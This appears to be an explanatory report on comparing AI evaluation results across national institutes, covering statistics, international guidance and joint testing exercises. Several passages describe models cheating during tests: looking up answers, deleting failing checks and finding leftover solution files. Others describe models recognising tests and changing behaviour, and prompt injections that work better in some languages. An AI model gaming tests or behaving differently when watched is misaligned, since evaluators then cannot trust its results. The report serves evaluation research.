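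Two countries can run the same test in the same way and still grade the answers differently. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but evaluators often use another AI model to judge open-ended answers, and two judges may disagree about an answer that is half right. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that its members completed in July 2026, advises evaluators to compare the AI judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample.

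Institutes comparing results need to test the same version of a model, and the product name alone doesn't identify it. The Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, a provider may limit how much text the model can take in at once, or store its parameters at lower precision to save money. Each institute should record the version, the provider, the date and whether safeguards were on.

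### Whether chance explains the gap

Even if all six match, two institutes will seldom report exactly the same score. Suppose A and B each drew a separate random sample of 500 items from the pool. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives:

- Institute A: √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points
- Institute B: √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points (2.05 before rounding)

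Laboratories that measure the same object compare their results with a normalised difference, and national metrology institutes use a similar ratio in their own comparisons. It divides the gap by the combined uncertainty, where each laboratory's uncertainty *U* is twice its standard error. Here *U* is about 4.3 points for A and 4.1 for B:

8 / √(4.3² + 4.1²) ≈ 8 / 6.0 ≈ 1.3

By convention, a value of up to 1 counts as agreement. At 1.3, sampling error alone is a poor explanation for the gap, since it would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. Checking only whether the two ranges overlap would miss this, because A's range (57.7% to 66.3%) and B's (65.9% to 74.1%) overlap slightly.

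If each institute had used 100 items instead of 500, the same scores would give a ratio of 0.6, and their results would appear to agree. When samples are small, a ratio below 1 is weak evidence of comparability, because a small test can fail to detect a large difference in method.

The formula for the standard error also depends on what the score is meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error suits generalised accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are treated as fixed rather than sampled.

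Suppose institutes A and B ran the same 500 items, and B's run got 60 items right that A's got wrong, while A's got 20 right that B's got wrong. The gap is 40 items, or eight points. Comparing the runs item by item reduces the uncertainty on that gap from 6.0 points to about 3.5, which raises the ratio of the gap to its uncertainty to 2.3. Institutes that can share items will therefore detect differences in method with much less testing.

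Once chance looks unlikely to explain the gap, the institutes can look for the cause, starting with the easiest check. B can run its grader on A's stored answers without querying the model again. If B's grader scores those answers at 67%, grading accounts for five of the eight points, and chance could easily produce the other three. If the score hardly changes, the institutes have to compare model versions and settings, then rerun A's items with B's prompts. All of this requires A to have kept its records. The Network recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider and all the settings, because a summary score is not enough.

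### Validity and reproducibility

Two institutes whose tests match in every respect can still be wrong in the same way, so a good test needs other qualities besides comparability. Researchers use several terms for these qualities.

Construct validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US government's AI testing centre. A researcher on the project, quoted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, said the team wanted to study how much uplift, or added ability, a novice can get from a model. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. But a novice with a correct answer still has to understand it, obtain the materials and carry out the procedure, so the score is good evidence about models' knowledge of chemistry but only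 indirect evidence about uplift.

A result has external validity if it holds outside the test. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, software developers took longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, despite expectations that they would be faster. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites the trial as a case where ability in the laboratory did not carry over to use. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have gone. But benchmarks still leave out the time people spend explaining a task and checking the result, which is the reason for the mismatch.

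Reproducibility means that another team gets consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is difficult to achieve with AI agents. Researchers at Princeton University frequently saw different outcomes when they gave agents the same task under identical conditions, so they ran each task five times. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but one may fail on the same tasks in every run while the other fails on different tasks each time. A single run would not reveal this difference. Some variation remains even when a model is set to its least random mode, partly because providers process many users' requests together.

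### The Network's best practice document

The Network's document is the closest thing to an agreed international method. The Network's members completed it for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists greater comparability between evaluations as one of its aims. The document is written for third-party evaluators, who did not develop the model they test, and it follows the order of their work.

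Evaluators begin by writing down why they are testing and which property they want to measure. They then survey existing benchmarks, inspect the items where they can, and check each benchmark's difficulty, quality and risk of leaked answers. Next they design the protocol, which sets out how to choose items, prompt the model and score its output. They run elicitation experiments, write and label the code, try small runs before the full one, and read the records of what the model did to look for bugs.

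The advice on elicitation is to divide the items into three separate sets: a handful for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. If evaluators tuned on the same items they used for the final score, they would find prompts that happen to suit those items and overstate what the model can do. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

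However, the split makes results harder to compare. A benchmark of 500 items would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, and with 125 items each, the ratio in the example above falls to about 0.7. To report on 500 items, an institute following the rule would need a benchmark of roughly 1,700 to 2,500. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more, so an institute with a small benchmark would do better to use fewer items for tuning.

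The document's most useful idea is to treat scoring answers separately from generating them. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria, marking scheme and graders, so that the scores are comparable. How they generate the answers should depend on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a particular prompt works better on one model than another, they should hold prompts and settings constant. To find out the most that each model can do, they should adapt the prompt to the model, since a prompt that suits one model may badly understate what another can do.

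This is sensible advice for one institute comparing several models, which is the situation the document mainly addresses. The document describes comparability "across models, versions, or time points" and does not mention comparability across testers. When two institutes each adapt their prompts to get the most out of the same model, their scores partly reflect their own skill and resources. They could limit this effect by using equal staff days, attempts and computing budgets, while each choosing its own prompts. Differences in skill would remain, but a reader could rule out a difference in resources.

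Evaluators are also advised to check early results against the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate substantial discrepancies, in case a faulty setup has degraded the model. This helps to catch errors but could weaken independence, because an institute that searches for bugs only when its results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

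The document leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous capabilities. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, that use existing benchmarks. It excludes safeguard tests, tests of behavioural tendency, human uplift studies and expert assessments. It also excludes agent tests, such as those in which a model runs commands to break into computers, although many of the same practices apply to them. The Network also leaves out how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every step, get the same score and disagree about whether that score indicates danger. Its members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

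Members have not settled what a test report should contain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises earlier discussions, they agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results, but did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. A common template would make it much easier to check whether two tests match.

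### NIST AI 800-2 and the EU Code

The Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to automated benchmark tests, for much of the detail. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's document follows the first two closely but does not cover most of the third, which deals with statistical analysis and how evaluators should qualify their claims.

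The American centre that wrote the draft also founded the Network. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST observed that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, and gave countering authoritarian influence as one purpose of its participation. Nine countries and the EU now share a starting point, which is progress. But the July document cites the initial draft, which one member can revise without the others, and governments outside the group may not see the result as neutral.

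Another NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a method for organisations to build customised assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all ones. A hospital may learn more from a test designed around its own work, but a foreign institute is unlikely to have run the same test.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, reproducibility and internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate within the test itself. The Network's document mentions these requirements in a footnote but does not explain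 how to meet them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organises more detailed advice around the same three qualities.

| | The Network's document | NIST AI 800-2 draft | EU Code, Appendix 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main users | Third-party evaluators | Technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Developers of the most advanced models that sign the Code |
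| Tests covered | Automated tests with existing benchmarks | Automated benchmark tests of models and agents | Evaluations of systemic risk, including attacks on safeguards |
| Elicitation | Enough for the purpose of the test | Depends on the purpose of the test | At least state of the art |
| After the score | Interpretation out of scope | Guidance on analysis and reporting | Developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |

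The Code is stricter about elicitation than the Network. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and must reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. The Code also suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. These quality standards are demanding, but they do not make results comparable, because two developers could both meet them while using entirely different test items, tools and numbers of attempts.

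The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with this requirement. These practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in hacking tests, and results from five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both are reasonable ways to draw out a model's ability, but a score from either would be hard to compare with a score from a single attempt under a fixed limit. Because the "state of the art" changes, an evaluation that satisfied the Code in 2025 may no longer do so in 2027.

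The Code relies on comparable results when it lets a developer skip some of the assessment for a new model that is no riskier than a reference model that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. If the models are tested on separate samples of 500 items, the difference between two mid-range scores is uncertain by about six points, which is hardly negligible. Testing both models on the same items would reduce this uncertainty.

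### When a matched test stops working

On a saturated benchmark, where models get nearly everything right, one model might score 98% and another 99%. With separate samples of 500 items, the normalised difference is only about 0.65, too small to reliably tell the models apart. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knows every answer would score about 98%. Saturation also makes institutes look more consistent than they are, because a clumsy tester and a skilled one will both report about 98%.

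Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, so testers increasingly keep their questions secret. Scale AI withheld DualChem's questions from developers, and in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on blind data with common metrics and scoring. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

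Keeping test items secret makes results harder to compare across countries. Institutes can compare results most precisely when they use the same items, but each additional holder could leak them. The Canadian institute, in a paper that accompanied the Network's document, argued for openness about methods while withholding details such as hazardous datasets and successful attacks on safeguards. NIST's programme avoids the problem by having one organisation run every model, but other governments then have to trust its results without seeing the questions. Institutes could also keep mostly separate pools of items and share a small secret set, which would show whether one pool is harder than another.

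Models can also cheat during the test. They may search for the answers online, delete a check that their code fails or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Suppose Institute B had left internet access on and the model looked up the answers to a fifth of the items. If its real accuracy was 62%, it would score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 62 = 69.6%, almost the same as the 70% that B reported. Switching off the internet prevents models from looking up answers online, and the Network recommends doing so where access is not essential. But if an agent needs the internet for its normal work, a test without access cannot measure how well it does that work.

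Evaluators have to read what the model did as well as count its successes, but agents produce far more text than people can read. Chen and colleagues report that after the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases. Testing is also expensive, which limits how often a second institute can repeat the work. Several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark.

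Small differences between protocols could also affect whether a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. For example, a model might recognise one institute's artificial office scenario as a test but not another's more realistic version. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the Network advises them to report any they find. Finding none proves little, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure this recognition, so two institutes cannot confirm that their tests are equally easy for a model to recognise.

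Even a careful test result may no longer hold once the model changes. Lee and colleagues observe that traditional safety certification assumes a fixed system, whereas many AI products depend on a model that another company can update without notice. A foreign regulator therefore needs to know which version an institute tested and whether that version is still on sale. If the model can be downloaded, the regulator can check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. If it runs only on the developer's computers, the regulator has to rely on the developer or test again, and a quick check on 100 new test items would usually miss a change of eight points.

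## What government institutes found when they tested models together

In autumn 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same AI model on the same school mathematics problems and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. The test was part of the first of the Network's three joint exercises, which are the best evidence so far of how well results from different countries agree.

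### The Network and its change of name

The Network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members first met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They published their second and third exercises at meetings in Paris and Vancouver.

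In December 2025 they met in San Diego, confirmed the present name and made the UK the Network's coordinator. The official explanation, in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is that the change reflects long-term priorities and the need for measurement science to keep pace with the technology. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from the digital-policy project CADE, describes a move away from a "narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". Politics may also have played a part, though the official announcement does not mention it. The British and American institutes had both dropped "Safety" from their names earlier in 2025, and a neutral title probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

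The work changed less than the name, because the joint exercises had been about measurement from the start. Members met again in New Delhi in February 2026 and in Seoul in July. The UK AI Security Institute lists papers that members published alongside their best practice document, including one from Singapore on testing whole systems instead of models alone and one from France on what to test first when staff and computing power are short.

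None of the exercises had legal effect or certified a model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the second exercise's results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the third exercise also aimed to improve methods rather than rank models.

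| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Do three institutes get the same result from the same model? | Do safeguards hold outside English, and can an AI model grade them? | How safely do agents act, and which settings change the result? |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed agents on fraud and data leaks, two on hacking |
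| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, plus two hacking benchmarks | 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools per language, plus two hacking benchmarks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; UK, Australia and EU for hacking |
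| Grading of answers | Automatic | AI judge, then people | Two AI judges and people; task success for hacking |

### How Singapore's score rose by six points

The first exercise used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 mathematics problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean.

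The gap between the American and Singaporean scores was 6.5 points, or about 86 problems. With uncertainties of about 1.0 and 1.7 points, the normalised difference is

6.5 / √(1.0² + 1.7²) ≈ 3.3

The measured gap between the institutes' results was well above 1, the limit for agreement, so chance was not a credible explanation. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the settings for how much text the model could write and how the software picked the final answer out of that text.

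Either setting can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. A model that reasons step by step may write several hundred words before stating its answer, and if the length limit cuts it off first, the software has no answer to mark. Software that looks for "18" might also reject "$18.00". The institutes did not publish how many errors came from each cause. After they aligned the settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the normalised difference from the American score fell to about 0.1.

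The same model now gave about 83 more correct answers, so more than 60% of the errors Singapore first recorded came from the test setup.

The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a normalised difference of about 1, which is at the limit. The British team seems to have used different worked examples, which may explain the gap. Comparing the two teams' logs item by item could settle whether the difference was real.

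A second disagreement arose because the institutes had deliberately chosen different prompts, not because of a bug. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the model's F1 score was 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving detailed instructions. Each score was valid for its prompt, so the Network reported the range instead of trying to correct it.

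The pilot is encouraging because three institutes found the cause of a large discrepancy within weeks. But the conditions were easy, since anyone could download the model, the questions were public, and the institutes had no reason to hide their logs. An institute testing whether a model can help with biological weapons could not share its transcripts so freely. GSM8K was also close to saturation, which partly explains why the aligned scores were so close.

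### Safeguards outside English

The American institute also ran the pilot model on MMMLU, a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise tested whether safeguards weaken in the same way.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Members translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran both models in every language. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators then checked its verdicts and overruled those they disagreed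 with.

Averaged across languages, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the published results do not identify which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a prompt to override earlier ones, produced much larger gaps between languages. Japan's institute found that they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. In the Korean tests, 98 injections worked only in Korean and 29 only in English.

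English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the best-performing other language scored about 8 points higher on one model and 14 on the other. French and English differed by only about one point overall, but French did better on private information and worse on injections. A regulator who saw only the averages would conclude that a model tested in English was nearly as safe in French or Japanese, and would miss the attacks where those languages were least safe compared with English.

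*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it answered unsafely in 35 of 375 attempts (9.3%) when given the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did the translation and grading, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the direction matches the Network's finding.

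### What the language scores measured

Some of the differences between languages came from the translations. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds more innocent. Machine translation turned the English word "Hello" into "Helo", and a model asked to translate it into Spanish refused because "Helo" is not an English word. The Telugu version of one dataset came from an English translation of a Japanese original, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second.

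The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to another 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model gave more than 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts in English. The scores for these languages therefore reflect whether the model recognised a dangerous request in Cantonese or Telugu more than how safely it writes in them.

A model could even appear safe because it handled a language poorly. Annotators marked many Telugu answers as harmless because the answers were unrelated to the question. A later model with better Telugu might give more harmful answers to the same prompts, even if its developer had not weakened any safeguard. An institute tracking the score over time could easily mistake the change for a decline in the developer's safety work.

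Still, most of the gap between languages seems real. When graders accepted an answer in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the two answers differed in content more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the graders had judged similar answers differently.

### How far AI judges disagreed with people

AI judges would let a small institute grade thousands of answers cheaply, so their reliability matters for shared testing. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Japanese has far more training data than Telugu, so a shortage of data cannot be the only cause of the disagreement.

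These rates seem to include disagreements over whether an answer counted as a refusal. The French rate was 8.3%, although the judge and the French annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time. Japan's institute reported that people found 81 of one model's 400 answers to Japanese prompts unacceptable. The judge caught only 41 of these, but it flagged no acceptable answers. The share of answers graded acceptable was therefore 80% with human graders and 90% with the judge, a difference about as large as the largest gaps between languages.

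The judge often missed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In this sample, all its errors were harmful answers it failed to flag, so it would work reasonably well as a first filter whose rejections people can trust, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

Human grades were also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes reversed an earlier decision. Most languages had few annotators, sometimes only one. Annotators could also see the judge's verdict and which model had written the answer. This probably pulled their grades towards the judge's and so understated how often humans and the judge disagreed.

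The third exercise used two judges, and both did worse on agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators, so applying the same correction for leniency to every language would have made the Mandarin scores less accurate.

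### Agents, fraud and leaked data

Agents use tools, so the institutes had to translate and check the tools as well as the prompts. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or data to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by accident, for example when a list of posts to publish included a password. France contributed tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones for the exercise on phishing, impersonation and other fraud.

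The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. English scores were slightly higher overall, at about 40% for the two agents together, but this held only for the larger agent. With 156 tasks, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way on a score near 46%, so many differences between languages are too small to interpret.

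The agents in the third exercise passed much less often than the chat models in the second, and Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe. This may well be right, but the scoring could also make an incompetent model look safe in the second exercise and unsafe in the third. A chat model that produced nonsense could count as safe, while an agent could fail an innocent task because it refused or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks.

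Translation caused some of the tool failures. If a task gives a customer's name in Hindi but the simulated database still lists it in English, the agent's search finds nothing. The institutes agreed to follow each language's usual coding conventions and checked the tools by hand, but they could not test every translated function. Some differences in results between languages may therefore come from broken tools rather than the agent's judgement.

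### Temperature, token limits and broken environments

In the second exercise's hacking tests, the UK ran Mistral Large on 40 tasks from the benchmark Cybench, ten times each in English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each, for another 130,000 attempts. The members found that using common prompts and one software platform for all of these runs made reviewing the results much faster than in the pilot, but their summary does not include success rates.

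In the third exercise, the European Commission's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025) and the British and Australian institutes ran hacking agents themselves. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they first ran two agents on the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks under common settings to check that their systems were consistent. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

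Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made one agent less accurate but did not affect the other. In Korea's separate tests on fraud and data leaks, a third agent showed no significant difference across eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Two institutes using different temperatures could therefore get matching scores on one model but not on another. The British institute recommends a quick trial on a few tasks to find the best settings for each model.

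The token limit caps how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can process. Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. This is consistent with the pilot, where a limit on output helped lower Singapore's score, because raising a limit helps only until the model has all the tokens it can use. That point depends on the model. One agent stopped early, while the other kept going but achieved little. The British institute cautions that more capable models may make better use of the extra tokens, so tests using a limit that was generous in 2025 could underestimate what a 2026 model can do.

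Changing a single tool or prompt made no significant difference to success rates. Faults in the simulated computers may have mattered more by lowering scores. The agents ran into these faults on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, though the tasks were still solvable by other routes. Institutes that all used the same environment would not find such faults by comparing final results.

### Who ran the models

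*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The UK and Singapore led parts of all three and ran models in each. Australia ran models in two, and France, Japan, South Korea, the EU and the United States each ran them in one. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments.

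Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute a lot to an evaluation without gaining the ability to run one. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Their evidence comes from published documents, which may leave out some roles and cannot show whether a country chose its role. Canada is rich, so lack of money is unlikely to explain every case. But the concern is fair for Kenya, whose language was among those the AI judges graded least reliably.

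Having one institute run the main tests while others translate and grade saves time, but it does not test whether a second institute would get the same result. Japan and Australia repeated parts of the second exercise on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results, but the report does not list their scores alongside Singapore's. The pilot is therefore the only exercise with a published score from each institute on the same test.

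Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, helped lead the pilot. It contributed only to the analysis of the hacking results in the second exercise and did not take part in the third.

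## Regional differences in values and what they do to test results

The institutes in the Network's joint exercises traced most of their disagreements to settings, translation and grading. Few were about how a safe model should answer. When two governments do differ on that, they can give the same outputs different scores without either making a mistake.

### Where values enter a test

Values affect what an evaluation measures, which answers count as right or wrong, and what threshold triggers action. Governments can share evidence much more easily when they disagree about what to measure or when to act than when they disagree about which answers are right.

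In a test of hacking skill, the model either takes control of the target computer or it doesn't, so officials in Beijing and Washington would mark the same attempt the same way. They can still apply different thresholds to the same score. If one government worries about a risk the other ignores, it can run an extra test without affecting existing results.

A test of how a model handles jokes about a head of state is harder to share. One government may mark a refusal as correct while another marks it as a failure, so they have no common score to which each could apply its own threshold.

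An evaluation is value-light if people with very different moral views would label its items the same way, and value-laden if they would not. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are mostly value-light, because the items concern laboratory technique, such as why a culture of bacteria died, and almost every country has joined the treaty that bans such weapons. Tests involving political speech, religion and sexuality are value-laden. When a teenager asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to be gay, some governments want it to reassure the teenager, while others treat reassurance as unlawful promotion of homosexuality. The law protects a satirical poem about a prophet in some countries and punishes it in others.

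Fairness is a stated goal in every region, but tests for it can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve 60 applicants from the first group and 40 from the second. It would pass a test that requires equal accuracy for both groups but fail one that requires equal approval rates. A country that wants lending to correct past disadvantage may reasonably prefer the second test, and more data can't prove that preference wrong.

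### Choices inside capability tests

Capability tests also reflect their designers' choices. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains. The model scored 96% on one mathematics competition, against 99% for the leading American model, but 44% against 78% on a private software test. More weight on mathematics would have narrowed the gap. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to suit the results, but a regulator mainly worried about hacking might still need different weights.

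Evaluators also choose the settings for a test. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July 2026, describes a joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One part used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so those scores do not describe the versions on sale. Two weeks earlier, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark. A difference in settings is the most likely reason the two GLM-5.2 scores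 differ.

Institutes can count how many flaws a model exploited without agreeing on when hacking is justified. Value-light tests like this still involve some value judgments, such as how to weight scores and which settings to use. But a reader who dislikes equal weights can recompute the ranking from the published scores, and an institute that prefers other settings can rerun the test.

Safeguard tests depend more on moral agreement than capability tests do, even on the same subject. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests for its GLM-5.2 assessment and gave each a clearly malicious purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. The model refused most of them, but it never refused on ten other tasks that asked it to build working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. Security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw needs fixing, so whether these responses count as safeguard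 failures depends on how a government weighs defenders' needs against the danger from attackers.

### One model, two scores

Suppose two regions use the same 1,000 prompts to test a model. Both want it to refuse 700 of them, only region A wants it to refuse another 150, and only region B wants it to refuse the remaining 150.

| Prompts | Region A wants | Region B wants | Model refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
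| 700 shared | Refusal | Refusal | 686 (98%) |
| 150 on A's list only | Refusal | An answer | 135 (90%) |
| 150 on B's list only | An answer | Refusal | 30 (20%) |

Each region tests the 850 prompts that it wants refused:

- Region A: (686 + 135) / 850 = 96.6%
- Region B: (686 + 30) / 850 = 84.2%

If both regions require 95%, the model passes in A and fails in B. An analyst who treated the two scores as separate samples would get a normalised difference of about 4.4, above the limit of 1 for agreement. The analyst might then spend weeks looking for a nonexistent faulty setting.

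The gap grows if each region also counts unwanted refusals as errors. Region A then credits the model for answering 120 of the prompts on B's list, for a score of 94.1% (941 of 1,000). Region B credits it for answering only 15 of the prompts on A's list, for a score of 73.1%.

The number of prompts on each subject also implicitly determines how much that subject counts toward the score. If B had written 30 prompts for its own list instead of 150, and the model had still refused 20% of them, B's score would have been (686 + 6) / 730 = 94.8%. That is more than ten points higher than the score with 150 prompts, although the model's behaviour is the same.

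Both regions can instead report the score on the shared core separately. They would then publish the same figure for it, 98% on 700 prompts, with a sampling error of about one point either way. Region A would also report 90% on its own list, and region B would report 20% on its own. A regulator in B could then see that the model does well on the prompts the two regions agree on and poorly on B's own list, which can't be seen from the single figure of 84.2%.

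### China's content-safety tests

Chinese officials have turned their labels into a detailed set of tests. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Two state agencies, SAMR for market regulation and SAC for standards, issued its successor under the same title in 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The new standard took effect that November and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

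The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports the same numbers for an October 2023 draft. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and the promotion of terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

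| What the test covers | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | To pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content the model generates | 2,000, on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Developers also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be acceptable.

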